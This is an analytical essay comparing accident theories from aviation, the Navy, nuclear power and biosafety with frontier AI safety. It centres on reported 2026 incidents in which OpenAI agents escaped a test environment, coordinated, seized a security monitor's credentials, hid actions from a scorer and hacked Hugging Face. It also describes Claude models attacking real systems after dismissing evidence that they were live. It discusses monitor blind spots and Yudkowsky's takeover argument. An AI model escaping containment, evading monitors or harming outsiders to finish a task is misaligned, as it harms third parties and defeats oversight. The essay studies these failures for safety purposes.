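The Navy learned this caution from a disaster on 3 July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner during a gun battle with Iranian boats, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter would. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, conclude that an organization that trains people to be skeptical of the machine can also fail, especially under stress.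 Scharre thinks more automation might have saved the airliner.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces part of the crew's confusion to a decision that the manufacturer, RCA, made more than a decade earlier. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so operators had to calculate this during combat by comparing readings taken at different times. The Navy's 153-page investigation report does not mention RCA. Even an excellent crew has to work with the design it is given, as does a hospital that buys a model from a frontier AI company. Dietterich's rule therefore has to cover the developer as well as the user.

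Scharre wrote in 2018 that nearly thirty years had passed without another accident like that of the Vincennes, but he warned that the Aegis record came largely from peacetime. On 22 December 2024, during operations against the Houthis in the Red Sea, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18, whose two aviators survived. The accident supports Scharre's warning, though one accident does not erase the difference between the two services.

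### Weapons without an operator

Scharre doubts that any organization could achieve high reliability with fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone able to intervene. High-reliability organizations learn by running the same system every day in the same conditions, but no exercise reproduces a war. An enemy also looks for the system's weaknesses and can exploit one until a person notices. Above all, the people who make such organizations reliable would be absent while the weapon was operating.

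He rejects the common argument that militaries should use the machines once they make fewer mistakes than people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 weapons each face one doubtful target. Human crews get it wrong 1 percent of the time, each for their own reasons, so about ten weapons hit the wrong target and it is almost never more than thirty. Identical machines have a 0.5 percent chance of sharing a flaw that this situation exposes. Their average is lower:

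0.005 × 1,000 = 5 wrong targets.

But once in every 200 such situations, all 1,000 weapons hit the wrong target. Scharre therefore asks how much damage a weapon could do before someone stopped it. The Patriot crews did not prevent either shootdown, but people could stop the system afterwards and change how they used it.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, has less faith in the operator. His CNAS report *Technology Roulette* (2018) describes the benefit of keeping people "in the loop" as small and declining. In Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), he explained that this is because commanders see most of a modern battle through computers, so a person who relies on a computer's data to approve that computer's recommendation is not an independent check.

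Danzig argues that armed forces underrate accidents because they mostly prepare for hostile acts. They justify technological superiority as a deterrent, but deterrence does not prevent mistakes. New weapons also spread quickly to countries with weaker safety standards and smaller safety budgets. A careful country can still suffer from another's escaped computer virus or malfunctioning AI, so Danzig wants rivals to agree on reporting systems, shared controls and joint emergency plans. He cites nuclear arms control as a precedent, since it was slow and imperfect but left the world with nine nuclear powers instead of the dozens that many experts had expected.

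### What the Center for AI Safety takes from each theory

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, draws on both theories. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he and two colleagues agree with Perrow that accidents are hard to avoid, even without competition or malice. They cite an error at OpenAI, where researchers tidying up code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model. The model was supposed to learn to write helpful text, but overnight it learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text.

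The high-reliability school holds that organizations can still make catastrophe less likely. A strong safety culture and outside review could help, as could several layers of defence, so that one layer can stop what another lets through. But the layers can all fail for the same reason, which is called common-mode failure. For example, a model that monitors another model from the same company may share its blind spots.

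In November 2026 the Center organized a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The complaint is mainly about structural risk, so a company could handle every incident well and still deserve it.

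### Three practices from other industries

Several proposals for frontier AI companies copy practices from industries with a longer record of managing hazards.

**No-fault incident reporting** comes from aviation. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain, but the airline warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 US aviation staff have sent reports of such mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, unless they involve a crime or an accident.

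For near-miss reporting to work in AI, the body that receives reports must be separate from the one that punishes, and competitors must be willing to learn from each other. Staff must also be able to recognize a near miss, which Maas doubted was always possible with AI. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people stop reporting when the form is confusing, nothing happens afterwards, or they fear someone will use the report against them.

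The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require some AI developers to report serious incidents, but neither offers no-fault reporting, which would waive penalties in return for a report. The EU requirement covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm. SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both laws focus on serious harm, although SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

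**Safety cases**, which are standard in Britain's nuclear industry, put the burden of proof on the operator. The operator has to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe for a particular use in particular conditions, and the regulator can refuse permission. In a safety case for AI, a company might argue that its model is incapable of a certain kind of harm, or that the controls around it would prevent that harm.

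Such an argument needs evidence that predicts behavior outside the test. Reactor physics provides better evidence of this kind than tests of a language model do, because a model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested. The argument also needs a skeptical reader. In 2006, a fire destroyed a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the team that prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

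Before releasing a model, companies that sign the EU Code must give regulators a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. This report is close to a safety case, but regulators do not have to approve it before the release. SB 53 has a weaker requirement that large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

**Containment levels** come from biosafety, where laboratories work at one of four levels depending on how dangerous the microbe is. Each level sets requirements for equipment, training and the building. At the top level, staff who handle viruses such as Ebola wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. Anthropic adopted a similar scheme for its AI models in 2023, in which more dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards.

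Virologists can choose a laboratory with suitable containment because they usually know beforehand what a microbe can do, but AI companies learn much of what a model can do only after training it. Containment can also fail, as it did in 2026, when several companies' models got out of test environments and into real systems. And while a microbe can stay in the laboratory for good, AI companies have a commercial reason to release their models, because they earn most of their money by letting the public use them.

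SB 53 and the EU Code both require companies to set risk thresholds and corresponding safeguards, but let the companies decide most of the content. A company that writes its own rules can also relax them, as Anthropic did with its commitments to pause.

### The system-safety objection

Engineers who apply system safety to AI think all of this may miss the main problem. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, adapts the work of Nancy Leveson, who led the 2009 critique of both older theories. His example is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Dobbe proposes designing the car and the job so that an ordinary lapse of attention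 does not kill anyone, because telling drivers to be vigilant is not enough.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes three objections. The first is that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and did not act on them. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank. Its risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in their model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

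They also argue that tests of a model do not show that the whole system is safe. One US health-care model used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had received less care than other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were looking for bias. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar complaint about AI safety research in general.

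Finally, Kroll and colleagues argue that managers cannot simply install a safety culture. In experiments, having a team member play devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the dissent is an act. Real dissent can also fail, as it did when managers overruled the engineers who warned against launching Challenger in the cold. Kroll and colleagues think the important thing is whether an organization has agreed beforehand that such a warning will be decisive.

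Kroll and colleagues also dismiss concern about existential risk from AI as a distraction from real systems. This does not follow from their method, because a hazard analysis can include a model that evades its monitors just as it can include a faulty valve.

The best high-reliability reply to Kroll and colleagues starts from their first objection. If people knew about the hazards, those disasters were not inevitable in Perrow's sense, and the organizations failed to listen. Kroll and colleagues also credit high-reliability research with showing that good practices can sometimes keep a system safe even though its parts are unreliable. This matters for AI because nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable model that is safe by design, so for now much of the protection has to come from the people who run it. The Navy could not simply put a new culture in place after the Vincennes either,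 but it built one over the following decades.

Kroll and colleagues' own example of success also supports the high-reliability view. Large internet companies such as Google set an "error budget" for each service. A target of 99.9 percent availability allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, and once a service has used up those minutes, the company holds back new features. Executives can override the rule, but the companies deliberately make this difficult. The rule works because managers accept it before they know which product it will delay, and because an outage hurts the company that causes it. Where most of the harm would fall on outsiders, Kroll and colleagues expect that companies won't bind themselves this way without regulation.

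## Whether frontier AI companies can learn from failure in time

In 2026, models from several frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models) entered other organizations' systems during security tests, and outsiders bore some of the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have described what their staff knew at each stage, which safeguards they relied on and what they changed afterwards.

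### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, without some of the safeguards it gives its public products. The models exploited flaws in the software around them to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They worked as agents, and hundreds of them shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. The timeline comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

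| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service. The leaders handling the incident do not know of the message board or what it means |
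| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
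| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face had already gone to the police, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

Some staff had worried about this kind of testing long before. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, describes emails in which two employees told executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. A Reuters story, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), reports security complaints dating from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, though the Times saw the emails.

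OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring techniques by studying this incident.

The company now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its most capable models with tools. It also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, whereas the new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.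 The rule also commits the company before anyone knows which project it will disrupt, much like the error budgets that Kroll and colleagues admire.

### Anthropic's changing explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything. An outside firm had built the tests. Because of a misunderstanding between that firm and Anthropic, the test machines had internet access, although the instructions told Claude they did not.

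The first review missed a fourth incident, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the incident in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admitted that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Yet the company had been doing other safety work. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, for roughly a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of these environments for faults such as rewarding a model for cheating. Automated monitors had caught some of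 these faults earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. The spring effort largely passed over the tests, especially those run by outside partners.

Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. On 30 July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). By 31 August it blamed both security and the model's behavior. In September it identified two faults in the models. They explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also regretted relying on what Claude said it believed.

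The strongest evidence for this change came from Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic re-ran the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still thinks that properly sealed test environments would have prevented all four incidents. The two explanations are compatible but require different fixes, and a company that stopped investigating after finding the first would have fixed only the test environments.

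### Normal accident or ordinary lapse?

Perrow's theory fits part of the OpenAI incident. OpenAI attributes its models' behavior to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other models away from their work. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI intended the agents in separate runs to work alone, so their influence on one another is a good example of interactive complexity.

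More than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the break-in, which does not suggest tight coupling. On-call staff could have stopped the test on 27 June with two weeks to spare. Perrow excluded Bhopal and Chernobyl from his category of system accidents because the mistakes were avoidable, and he might have excluded this one too.

High-reliability researchers would recognize most of the lapses. Staff saw a small anomaly and did not get word of it to the people who needed it. Anthropic did not check that a supposedly sealed environment was sealed. Perrow's point about hindsight is a fair defence of the on-call staff, who may have seen many alerts that came to nothing. It is a weaker defence of the executives, because the two employees could see that nobody was watching the tests without predicting a message board.

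### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger disaster and coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a departure from safety norms comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They draw four mechanisms from earlier research and illustrate them with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019:

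- Production pressure. NASA's launch schedule kept slipping, until engineers who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The OpenAI executives' reply to their two employees is a similar case.
- False assurance from prior success. Each shuttle flight that survived damage to its O-rings made the next one easier to approve. AI companies can read a clean release of one model as evidence about the next, more capable one.
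- Structural secrecy. Division of labor and reporting lines keep information from the people who could act on it, without anyone hiding it. At OpenAI, one team knew in late May what the leaders did not know on 5 July.
- Erosion of independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. AI companies largely define, run and enforce their own safety tests.

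OpenAI invited METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, to examine the incident. But according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the company asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excludes the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June and the response on 5 July, which someone investigating the organization would most want to examine.

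The closest parallel to the O-rings may be at Anthropic. The company had seen milder versions of both faults in earlier models and described them in its public reports, just as NASA's engineers had openly documented the damage to the seals. In September Anthropic wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of these known faults could be.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that AI companies may be structurally predisposed to drift toward failure. Their cases cannot support a forecast, because all three ended in disaster. They accept that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. If, hypothetically, 1,000 organizations drifted and three suffered a catastrophe, a researcher who studied only those three would find drift every time, even though it led to disaster in 0.3 percent of cases. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies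 that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, including aviation and nuclear power. If drift is that common, finding it at an AI company is a reason to look harder, but does little to show how likely a disaster is.

### When the failing part pursues a goal

The older theories deal with parts that break, and a broken part does not search for a way around a repair. OpenAI closed the agents' known routes on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had found new ones.

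Numbers make this worse. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. Suppose that each made ten attempts to get past a safeguard, and that each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success (both figures are invented). The chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.9999^12,000 ≈ 0.70.

If agents share what they find, only one of them has to get past a safeguard before the others can do the same. A safeguard that looks excellent against random faults can therefore be poor against agents that keep searching for a way past it.

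A model can also disable the safeguards around it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that the agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. At Anthropic, a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. This is a common-mode failure, since the same false belief caused both the model's judgment and the check on it to fail.

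But a model, unlike a valve, can refuse to continue. Some OpenAI agents judged the hacking unethical and left the group. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it identified its target as real, although it usually kept attacking when the company re-ran the episode. Anthropic found no coordination between its models and no attempt to hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents did coordinate and hide their actions, but they were mainly trying to deceive an automated scorer.

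*The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Anthropic researchers presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, suggests that accidents are a likelier future than deliberate pursuit of wrong aims. The researchers gave models the same problem many times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the scatter between attempts:

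error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". For example, suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance, so its incoherence is 1.

The researchers tested models from the Claude Sonnet 4 generation on science questions, coding and other tasks. Errors became more scattered as tasks got harder and as models reasoned for longer. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones. The researchers therefore expect AI to cause accidents like industrial ones more often than it consistently pursues a goal nobody gave it.

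Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but rejects this conclusion. The method needs a known right answer, so it cannot assess open-ended work, where there may be none. Kinne also describes a failure outside the two categories, in which a model can stay consistent and pass its tests while its outputs gradually drift from reality. Kinne founded a company to detect such drift and so has a commercial interest in the point, but the objection about right answers is sound.

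The 2026 incidents do not fit neatly into either category. OpenAI's agents looked like a hot mess, because they got in each other's way and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answers, to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scorer did not perform. But Anthropic's models each stuck to one task for 10 to 34 hours of work. A narrow goal and enough persistence were sufficient for them to do harm without a grand aim of their own, so evidence that models rarely hold long-term aims is less reassuring than it sounds.

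### The failure that allows no second attempt

Every organization in this history that became safer did so after something went wrong. The US Navy changed how it used Aegis after shooting down an airliner, and stock exchanges rewrote their rules after the flash crash. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this method will not work for AI that is far more capable than people. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Engineers ordinarily build something, watch it fail and correct their theory, but he argued that nobody would survive this kind of failure to make the correction. He returned to this problem, which he calls irretrievability, in a 2026 post.

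Testing beforehand is a weak substitute, for a reason that has nothing to do with AI. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under statisticians' rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who ran 1,000 of these evaluations would have a 96 percent chance of seeing no break-in.

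Aviation regulators set a much stricter threshold, expecting a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the known failure rates of parts and the physics of the aircraft. AI developers have no comparable theory to calculate from.

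The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. In every case the newer models first correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for the real world.

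Many people reply to Yudkowsky that nobody has to go straight from safe systems to lethal ones, because weaker models fail first and developers can learn from those failures. The 2026 incidents are good evidence for this. Booth describes the immediate consequences at Hugging Face as limited, both companies changed their practices within weeks, and Anthropic discovered its own problem because OpenAI had published.

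Yudkowsky anticipated this reply in *AGI Ruin*. He expects some of the most dangerous problems to appear only once a system is capable enough for failure to be fatal. A model that has no chance of overpowering its developers has little reason to try, so its good behavior reveals little about what it would do if it could succeed. He also expects a fast gain in capability to break many safeguards at once, including those that worked on weaker models, which would be a common-mode failure.

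Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if AI abilities jump, and weaker if they grow gradually enough for each generation of models to expose some of the next one's faults. Anthropic's experience supports both sides. Earlier models had shown milder forms of the faults behind its incidents, as one would expect if abilities grow gradually, but the company's pre-release tests did not reveal how severe those faults had become.

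An organization also has to act on warnings before the danger grows. OpenAI first saw the message board nearly eight weeks before the investigation that uncovered the attack, and it resumed the tests in between.
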